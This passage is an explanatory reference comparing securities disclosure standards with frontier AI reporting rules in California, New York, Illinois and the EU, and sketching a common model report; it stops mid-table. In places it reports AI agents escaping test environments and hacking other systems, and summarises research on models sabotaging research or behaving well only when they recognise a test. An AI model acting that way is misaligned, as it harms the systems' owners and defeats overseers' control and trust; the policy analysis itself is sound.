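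The 2017 Prospectus Regulation replaced the directive but kept its instruction to base the detailed rules on international standards, again naming IOSCO. The IOSCO list has therefore remained a recognized source of European law for over twenty years, although companies preparing a European prospectus work from the EU's own, longer annexes and may never look at the original.

IOSCO later became less ambitious. In 1998 it had asked its members to take all the steps needed to accept a particular list of disclosures. In 2007 it published principles for companies that sell or list bonds abroad, to fill a gap in the 1998 standards. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes these principles as useful guidance for regulators developing or reviewing their rules. Such guidance is easier to agree on, but two regulators can both follow it and still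 require different documents.

### What happened to Form 20-F

In the United States, the ten IOSCO items are still the first ten items of Form 20-F. The SEC placed most later requirements under Item 16, which grew into a long series.

| Adopted | Change | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Audit committee, code of ethics, auditor's fees and share buybacks added | 16A to 16E |
| 2008 | Changes of auditor, and differences from American corporate governance, added | 16F and 16G |
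| 2011 | Safety at mines in the United States added | 16H |
| 2020 | Five-year table of selected financial figures removed | 3.A |
| 2021 | Auditors that American inspectors cannot fully inspect added | 16I |
| 2022 | Insider trading policies, and recovery of pay awarded in error, added | 16J and 6.F |
| 2023 | Cybersecurity added | 16K |

Several of these additions began in Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to much of the 2003 group, and later statutes led to the items on mine safety and foreign auditors. The SEC had helped write the IOSCO standards, but it could not promise that legislators would not change the form. It put most of the new questions outside the common items, so a foreign company could at least see which parts of the form were specific to the United States.

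The removal of the five-year table was a different kind of change, because the table came from IOSCO's Item III. The SEC reasoned that readers could find older figures in earlier filings, which were by then easy to search online. The EU had dropped its separate table of selected figures from the main company document in 2019, although it still required key figures in the summary. The two largest users of the list removed the same item within two years of each other, by separate decisions. The 1998 text still contains the table, so a company that follows the current American form can produce a document that falls short of the original standard.

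Accounting rules, which had limited the value of the list from the start, moved in the other direction. In 2005 the SEC's *First-Time Application of International Financial Reporting Standards* let companies that were switching to international standards file two years of accounts under them instead of the usual three. Two years later the SEC stopped requiring the reconciliation to American rules. *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* limits this relief to accounts that follow the standards as the international board issued them. Accounts that follow a country's own modified version do not qualify, which gives companies a reason to avoid national variations. These accounting changes probably did more to make a single document practical than any change to the ten items.

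The SEC also dealt with two complaints from 1999. *Foreign Issuer Reporting Enhancements* (Lander and Kenniff, 2008) describes the SEC's proposals to shorten the six-month deadline for annual reports and to let companies test once a year whether they still counted as foreign. The SEC adopted both later in 2008 and eventually set the deadline at four months. A company with a December year-end must now file its annual report by April 30, a month after its previous audited accounts become too old for most offerings. Under the 1999 rules, this gap could last three months.

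The yearly test addressed a warning from the Federation of European Stock Exchanges that a company could suddenly face different rules because Americans had briefly owned more than half of its shares.

### Who uses the form now

The federation had also predicted in 1999 that few foreign companies would choose the United States as their only foreign market. It expected most internationally minded companies to list or register in three or more markets. The case for a common document depended on companies doing this.

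The SEC (2025) found that about 55% of the companies that now file Form 20-F had little or no trading in their shares outside the United States. In 2003 the most common home countries of foreign private issuers were Canada and the United Kingdom. Twenty years later the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands, and the most common headquarters was in mainland China. A company that lists only in New York writes no second prospectus, so it saves nothing when other countries require the same items. It still benefits from the lighter American requirements for foreign companies, which the SEC designed partly on the assumption that another regulator was supervising those companies.

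These figures come from a consultation the SEC opened in June 2025 on who should qualify as a foreign private issuer. The SEC explained in its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* that it wanted the definition to fit the companies its concessions were meant for. Pryor Cashman's *Foreign Private Issuers Continue to Encounter Rocky Shores in the U.S. in 2026* counts 69 requests for comment and over 90 responses. The options include a minimum amount of foreign trading, a listing on a major foreign exchange, an SEC assessment of the company's home rules, and new mutual recognition systems.

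Most of these options would change who may use Form 20-F but not its questions. They could still have a large effect on the common items, because a company that lost its foreign status would move to the forms for American companies, which do not follow the IOSCO list. Fewer companies would remain on Form 20-F, but a larger share of them would have a use for a document that works in several countries. Mutual recognition would be the most far-reaching option and would depend on the same trust between regulators as the system with Canada.

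Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reported that the SEC's agenda listed a proposal on foreign private issuers for October 2026. No such proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

Congress has already removed part of one concession by requiring directors and officers of many foreign companies to report their holdings of the company's shares. The SEC put the statute into its rules in March 2026 with *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure* (2026). The Federation of European Stock Exchanges had questioned the old exemption 27 years earlier. It suggested that insiders who already reported at home should file the same reports in the United States, which would have spared them a second set of rules.

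Form 20-F may soon change again. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal to simplify what companies disclose about executives' pay, would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) dates the proposal to November 13 and says the existing requirements stay in force while the SEC takes comments.

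## Comparing what frontier AI developers must report in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

IOSCO's working party began by comparing its members' rules, and a group drafting a common AI model report would have to do the same. The four sets of rules that matter most are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the EU's AI Act, which most leading developers follow through the EU Code of Practice. The three state laws are close copies of one another. The EU asks for a much longer report, uses a lower compute threshold, and keeps most of the document confidential.

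### How the rules came about and when they apply

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that developers already published some safety information voluntarily, but not consistently, and concluded that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. Those changes became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026) S. 8828, replaced the original text with one that repeats most of SB 53 word for word. Illinois's governor signed that state's frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on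 Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The states therefore already have something like a list of core items. They got it in about nine months, whereas IOSCO needed eleven years, but the states could copy California's text and had no differences of legal tradition or language to settle.

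In the EU, the AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. A company that does not sign the Code must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. The Act's duties for frontier models began on August 2, 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

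### The requirements side by side

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the four sets of rules in a guide that it last updated on July 28, 2026. Its comparison and the legal texts give this picture:

| Field | California | New York and Illinois, where they differ | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must report more | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
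| Which risks | Weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks by a model acting alone, and loss of control | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risks the provider identifies |
| When | Before or at release | Same | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider first sends an interim report |
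| To whom | The public, on the developer's website | Same | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models |
| What the report contains | Seven basic facts. Large developers add four summaries about risk | Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format | A description of the model, reasons for accepting its risks, test results, safeguards, security and future plans |
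| What is public | The whole report, apart from redactions | Same | A summary, if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| What the developer may remove | Trade secrets and information that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that the law protects | Same | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security laws require. From the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
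| Outside evaluation of the model | Optional, but large developers must describe its extent | Same | Required, with two exceptions |
| Outside audit of the company | None | Illinois: every year from 2028 | No general yearly audit |
| Updates | A new report for each substantially modified model | Same | When the reasons for accepting the risks weaken, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
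| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the state threshold is ten times the EU's. Both could change. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update its definitions. The department must consider the thresholds in international standards, which could bring the two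 systems closer together.

In Illinois, the duty to publish a model report has no separate start date, so it begins when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then, large developers must summarize the risk assessments they made under their "frontier AI framework", a published document that sets out how a company manages catastrophic risks, but Illinois does not require that framework until January 1, 2028. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

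### What the reports have in common

The state laws require every frontier developer they cover to publish the same seven facts about a model, none of which shows how dangerous it is: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

That information comes only from large developers, which must also summarize:

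- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took under their framework.

The last summary should normally cover safeguards, even though the state laws do not explicitly require it, because a framework must explain how the company reduces the risks it finds.

The EU report covers the same four subjects in far more depth. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It finds that the model could, and adds a filter that blocks such requests. In its state reports, the developer could use one paragraph to describe the test, the result, the outside laboratory that helped and the filter.

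For the EU, the company would have to explain how it ran and scored the test, how it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and, where applicable, how the scores compared with those of people. It would supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It would compare the risk with and without the filter and describe the filter's limitations. It would also have to justify why the remaining risk was acceptable, and state how much safety margin it had left and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail.

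This justification is the largest difference in content. The state laws require a developer to summarize its risk assessment, but not to argue in the report that releasing the model was reasonable. The developer must, however, describe in its framework how it reviews assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model, so a reader may be able to infer the reasoning from the two documents.

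The state laws call for standardized reporting but set no length, headings or level of detail for the four summaries, so two AI developers can comply with SB 53 with documents that are almost impossible to compare. IOSCO's list, by contrast, specified how many years of share prices a company had to give. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, but this helps less than it could because the act does not define a format or a set of fields.

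All three states let a developer include the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model. The public summary under the EU Code must describe, at a high level, the assessment results and the safety and security measures, which are nearly the same subjects that the state summaries cover. A large developer could therefore use one public document in all four places now, and would need a separate text mainly for the confidential part of the EU report.

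### Similar names for different risks

The state laws define catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
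- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three resemble those on the state list, but the fourth, harmful manipulation, has no state equivalent. This means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through persuasion tailored to each person. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

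The difference on cyberattacks may matter more than the one on manipulation, because the EU and the states use the same word and readers can miss that they define it differently. If criminals use a model to find weaknesses in a power grid and then direct the attack themselves, the EU Code treats this as a central example of cyber risk. It probably falls outside the state laws' definition, because people supervised the attack. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low cyber risk in California and a high one in the EU for the same model.

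The states also exclude risks from lawful federal government activities and from information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere. The single-incident rule excludes a thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each. The EU Code has no numerical threshold, but the risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market.

Even the states did not copy one another exactly. In California and New York, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. Illinois also exempts sharing mainly for research. A company that gave a university early access to a model purely for research might therefore have to publish a report in California but not in Illinois.

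### A public document and a confidential one

Developers publish their state reports but send the EU report to a regulator, so the EU can ask for more sensitive information. The EU report must include a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, which companies would not willingly publish for competitors to read. The report must also describe security measures in enough detail to show whether they would stop particular kinds of attackers.

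The developer must send the AI Office this report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the developer. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the developer has some room to argue that none is needed.

The states give developers fairly broad grounds to redact what they publish, but a developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original information for five years. This is better than the 1998 IOSCO standards, which had no such rule. Its weakness is that large developers publish summaries, so a company can omit an awkward test result without redacting anything.

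A developer cannot make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. Whether a selective summary is misleading could become the main legal question about these reports. The state acts do not define "materially" and, unlike most securities laws, they impose no general duty to disclose other important facts. The EU Code comes closer to such a duty, because its report must include whatever the AI Office needs to understand whether a model materially changes the overall risks. Examples include a new training technique or model reasoning that is harder for people to read.

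The states do receive some confidential information. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records laws. The EU report partly overlaps with them, because the provider must describe its own use of the model, including to develop or test other models.

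New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a statement about itself, which California does not. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if something changes.

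### Updates and outside checks

A state report describes a model on the day of its release. A developer needs a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the phrase can mean different things at different companies.

Suppose that two months after a release, researchers discover a simple way around the model's filter on questions about viruses. No new state report is due, because the model has not changed. The company would have to update its EU report, because the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must also renew the report at least every six months, except in some cases, such as when the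 model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The four systems also differ in how they rely on outsiders. Under the EU Code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model itself, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code calls for giving evaluators adequate time and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. In the states, a large developer has to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

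From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents and decide whether the company substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. METR points out that the audit checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. In that respect it resembles a securities regulator's review of a prospectus.

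A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 would require a yearly check by an outside verifier there too. The verifier would also review whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements conflicted with the findings. From 2029 the state would have to accredit the verifiers. If the bill passed in that form, a developer operating in both states would face two reviews a year of much the same material under different rules.

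### Two examples

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 operations and offers it in the EU and all three states. The model is over the EU threshold but at only 30% of the state threshold. The developer must therefore give the AI Office a full report, unless the Office agrees that the model does not pose systemic risk. The states require nothing for this model, even if the company is very large and has bigger models that the state laws do cover.

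That could change without a new model, because the states count later training towards the total. If the developer uses more than another 7×10^25 operations to improve the model, the total passes 10^26 and the state rules apply.

A company with $200 million in yearly revenue might train a model with 2×10^26 operations. The model would be over every compute threshold, but the company would be below the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The company would have to publish the seven basic facts, now in California and from January 2027 in the other two states. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the states and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The states would not require it to produce risk summaries or a framework, or to have an audit.

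| Duty | 3×10^25 operations | 2×10^26 operations, $200 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full EU report to the AI Office | Yes, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt |
| Outside evaluation under the EU Code | Yes, with the two exceptions | Yes, with the two exceptions |
| Basic facts in state reports | No | Yes |
| Risk summaries in state reports | No | No |
| State framework and Illinois audit | No | No |

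The revenue test combines the revenue of companies under common control. If a technology group with $10 billion in revenue bought a controlling stake in the second developer, the developer would count as large and would have to provide the risk summaries for its next model.

The fines for missing documents also apply only to large developers. If the second company published no report, it would break California law, but the attorney general could not seek the act's civil penalty. In the EU, the rules apply regardless of revenue, although small companies may give less detail. Neither model would have a public risk assessment under state law, but the AI Office would receive a detailed one for each.

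### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The first prominent test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rules on model reports would not have helped much either, since developers do not have to report on models they are still testing internally.

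OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California does not seem to have amended its reporting rules before September 30, the governor's deadline for signing that year's bills (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). Around the start of December, the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill for stronger safeguards and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). In New York, the RAISE Act's section on model reports was still the April 2026 version when Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* was last checked on October 24.

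No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public, and the EU may act first. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act, which would leave the EU with a gap similar to California's.

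### The federal government and other countries

No US federal law requires a public model report. A June 2026 presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework concerns access to the models, and it is unclear what documents, if any, developers must hand over. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

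The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of a model at the government's request. A developer can therefore face stronger federal pressure over a release than the state laws impose, while the public learns less about the reasons.

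Congress could still override the state reporting requirements. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, a 2025 House bill, would temporarily stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then.

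SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. No federal law had done so by autumn 2026, when *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compared the three state laws and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California should implement SB 53.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a comparable duty. Companies whose systems exceed a training compute threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. As in the EU, companies report to a regulator rather than directly to the public.

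## Drafting a common AI model report: existing attempts and a worked outline

Several groups have written common formats for reporting on AI risks. The most widely used, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), asks about a company's general practices and does not produce a model report. Researchers have written formats that come closer. None has legal force, but a drafter could borrow from all of them.

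### The OECD's Hiroshima framework

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. One result was a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organizations that develop advanced AI, including assessing risks and reporting on them publicly. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how organizations applied the code, and the OECD wrote a questionnaire for this.

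From July 9 to September 6, 2024, the OECD tested a draft reporting framework with 20 organizations from 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD planned to compare the draft with existing reporting frameworks after the pilot, to avoid duplication. IOSCO's working party, by contrast, compared national rules before drafting its standards.

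The OECD launched the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections, and 25 organizations filed reports that year. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that the open-ended questions let very different organizations take part but made the answers hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described practices across the whole company, one wrote mainly about specific models, and ten did both.

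The reports also varied in length. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google and 10 for Anthropic. A shorter report is not necessarily worse, since some organizations linked to documents they had already published. But a company can change or delete a linked page, and readers may then be unable to tell what it reported in a given year.

Some of the trouble came from the questions, many of which asked only whether an organization did something, not how, so companies could say they had a privacy policy without giving details. Most companies did not distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they planned. They described programmes for testing dangerous behaviour but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, more figures, and examples of good answers. They also expected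 some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. In earlier interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, companies had objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

Version 2.0 followed on May 28, 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. The OECD particularly wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part. OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had promised to file.

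By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public register listed 35 reports under version 2.0. Among companies that train large general-purpose models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere had filed, and Google probably had too. Amazon and Mistral AI had promised reports that were not yet on the register. Meta and xAI did not appear in either round. Most of the other filers do not train frontier models, including the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea.

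The OECD staff article *Inside AI risk management* says the new version makes practices easier to compare because several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. A second OECD article, *Governing agentic AI*, gives an example. Of the first 31 organizations to report, 26 build or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

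Counts like these show which practices are common, but not whether OpenAI assesses its agents better than Anthropic does. They also give a consultancy with fewer than ten employees the same weight as either company. No outside review of the version 2.0 reports seems to have appeared yet. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the version 2.0 reports it receives by January 15, 2027.

The main limitation for a drafter is that an organization files one report for all its AI. A company could release three models in a year, find that only the third was dangerous, and still give one general answer about how it tests them. The OECD also publishes every answer in full and tells organizations to leave out anything sensitive, so a report could not include most of what the EU asks for.

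Filing a report has no legal effect, and the OECD warns that it does not count as compliance with any other framework. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but do not assess the answers. The OECD may remove an organization from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting in ways that contradict its report.

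### One format for internal use under three laws

Model reports leave a gap in covering internal use. Developers often use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before releasing it, and they may never release some models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower format to address this gap, with one standard for reporting the risks of internal use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it in April, mainly for the teams at AI companies that test models.

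The guide covers two threats. An AI model might act harmfully on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the company's research, or an employee might misuse or steal a model. For each, the company presents evidence on whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts harmfully | Tests of ability, and the share of the company's AI research the model does | Behaviour in tests, and any misbehaviour in real use | What the model may do, and how the company monitors it |
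| An employee misuses or steals the model | How much more help it gives than public models | Staff vetting, and breaches of security rules | Who has access, and what controls apply |

The grid is useful because the three kinds of evidence stay valid for different lengths of time. A company that argues a model is safe because it cannot do serious damage may have to abandon that argument when it releases the next version. Evidence about controls lasts longer if the company keeps testing them. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, because very capable models will have both the means and the opportunity to do damage. This evidence is also the hardest to get, since models sometimes behave well only because, apparently, they recognize a test.

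The guide ties the size of each report to how much has changed. If a new internal model significantly undermines the company's last safety argument, the company sends the regulator a full update within 14 days. If the model undermines only part of the argument, the company sends a shorter update on what changed, also within 14 days. While the argument still holds, the company reports every three months, the normal schedule in California and New York. It can reuse recent test results and mostly repeat the previous report if little has changed.

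The legal regimes do not all cover the same models, and the guide handles this much as a company in 1998 could handle different tests of materiality. It focuses on internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. But California's law covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, so the guide also recommends at least a brief report for any model above that threshold.

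The company puts its evidence on employees in a separate confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and access rules could help a dishonest insider. The evidence on the model's behaviour is better suited to a public summary. If the company leaves out a kind of evidence the guide lists, it should explain why, so readers can tell a deliberate omission from a gap. It should also present the strongest arguments against its conclusion.

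These recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several places. They draw partly on reports that Anthropic had already published, but no company seems to have announced that it follows the guide. Illinois passed its law three months later. Its rules on internal use are close to California's, so the format should need little change for Illinois.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a different list for the same laws in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Their list has 15 questions, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Like Delaney and colleagues, they would give the public a general summary and send sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties.

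The two groups define internal use differently. Suppose a company's staff use the ordinary public version of a model to write training data for its successor. Charnock and colleagues count this as internal use because the work shapes the company's future AI. Delaney and colleagues would probably leave it out, because they cover released models only when staff use a version with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public one. Two companies following different proposals could therefore report on different sets of models. A common format needs to define the activity it covers before it lists any questions.

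### METR's example of a model report

The closest existing draft of a common model report is one section of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote the document as an imaginary developer's account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The version of November 18, 2025 draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on California's law. Anyone may copy it, but METR says it is not a recommendation and may not fully comply with either set of rules.

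The section on model reports has five headings, under which the company describes the model, gives its reasons for going ahead, documents the risks and safeguards, attaches reports from outside evaluators, and explains any developments that change the overall risk. The order and most of the content come from the EU Code.

METR's footnotes show where California's requirements fit. The release date, languages, types of output and restrictions take up one line of the model description, and California's four risk summaries correspond to parts of the longer EU section on risks. Only the developer's website and contact details have no obvious place. METR also uses colours to distinguish text taken from the Code or the AI Act, text taken from SB 53, and text it added itself, so a company can see which law a sentence comes from. Arthur Andersen wanted something similar for Form 20-F in 1999.

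METR's example suggests that California's content would fit inside the EU report with little rewriting. But the two reports have different readers, and the example addresses this only with a commitment to publish a summary of each model report, without specifying the summary's structure in detail. A common template would help most with that summary.

METR also provides an outline for quarterly reports on internal use, with headings for theft of the model, misuse by employees, and AI that pursues unintended goals. By mid-2026, companies could therefore choose between three outlines for these reports, each with different headings.

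Another standard, STREAM, deals in detail with one part of a model report, the account of tests for chemical and biological dangers. METR and Delaney and colleagues both point to it, and researchers have used it to compare recent model reports. Delaney and colleagues urged regulators or industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, to write standard templates for internal-use reports. As of early December 2026, no industry group or standards body seems to have published a template for a whole model report.

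| Format | One report describes | Designed for the laws of | Confidential part | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework, version 2.0 | An organization's practices | No particular country | No | 35 organizations |
| Delaney and colleagues | Internal use of the riskiest models | California, New York, EU | Yes | None |
| Charnock and colleagues | Internal use for important AI work | California, New York, EU | Yes | None |
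| METR's example | One model | EU, California | Yes, with a public summary | None |

### An illustrative outline

The outline below is this reference's own illustration of what a common model report could look like if its drafters followed IOSCO's method. No regulator or developer has proposed it, and using it would not guarantee compliance with any law.

Like the IOSCO standards, the common report is narrow. It covers only the public release of a single new or substantially modified frontier model. It leaves out incident reports, companies' general safety frameworks and regular reports on internal use, which have their own deadlines and readers. National law would still decide which companies have to report.

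The document has three parts. The core items are public and the same in every country. A confidential part gives regulators more detail under the same item numbers, and national annexes cover items that only some governments require. Each core item begins by stating its purpose, as the IOSCO items did.

| Core item | Purpose | Standard: what the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer and model | To show who is responsible and which version the report covers | Company name, website and contact details; model name, version and release date; languages and types of output; for a modified model, what has changed |
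| 2. Uses and access | To show who can use the model and for what | Intended uses and restrictions; each version on offer and how people obtain it; whether the company uses the model to build or test others |
| 3. Development and intended behaviour | To show how the model differs from earlier ones | A general account of its training; the main differences from the company's previous model; the principles it should follow and the subjects on which it should refuse to help |
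| 4. Risks assessed | To show which dangers the company looked for | A separate finding for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks directed by people, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by the model alone, and loss of control; or "not assessed", with the reason |
| 5. Test results | To let readers check and compare the evidence | For each main test: what it measured, the version tested, the number of tasks and attempts, scores with and without safeguards, a comparison, any threshold set beforehand, and the main limitations |
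| 6. Safeguards | To show what reduces each risk | Each main safeguard, the risk and versions it covers, its general limits, and whether it is already working or only planned |
| 7. Outside evaluation | To show who else tested the model, and how freely | For each risk in Item 4: the evaluator, dates, working days, type of access and source of payment; or a statement that no outsider tested for it |
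| 8. Release decision | To show why the company thought the remaining risk acceptable | Who decided, and why; the strongest evidence against the decision; what would change it; steps taken under the company's framework |
| 9. Omissions and changes | To distinguish missing information from nothing to report | Each omission, its item number and the general reason; the version number of the report and a dated list of changes |

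Several of these standards respond to faults in earlier formats. Item 6 separates working safeguards from planned ones because many of the first OECD reports did not. Items 4, 7 and 9 require the company to say when it has nothing to report, as IOSCO did for shareholders. They also require it to mark its omissions, which IOSCO did not. The answers must be in the document itself, though a company may add links for further reading.

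Item 4 splits cyberattacks into two findings because the EU counts attacks that people direct and the states do not. A company can then give the same answers everywhere, and readers can see which kind of attack each answer covers.

The core does not name particular tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest two existing tests for measuring how well models do AI research and software engineering, but warn that the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much. The drafters could recommend tests in a separate list and revise it every year without changing the core.

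Under Item 8, developers would publish a short version of the justification they now have to give only to the EU's AI Office. This would raise the standard, as IOSCO's 5% threshold did for foreign companies in the United States. Drafters who wanted to keep to existing duties could move the reasons to the confidential part and leave only the steps taken under the framework in the public part.

A developer below the states' revenue threshold would need to complete only Items 1 and 2 for the states, because those items contain all seven basic facts that the state laws require. It might still have to complete the full document for the EU.

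The reports should also be easy to find. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that researchers found some of these summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documents. A single public register of model reports, like the one the OECD keeps for its framework, would avoid this.

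### Two items for an invented model

Suppose an imaginary company, Northgate AI, releases a model called Lapwing 2 on March 1, 2027, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It trained the model with 4×10^26 operations and has yearly revenue of $3 billion, so it has to report in all four places. All figures below are invented.

Its entry under Item 5 for cyberattacks might read as follows:

| Field | Answer for Lapwing 2 |
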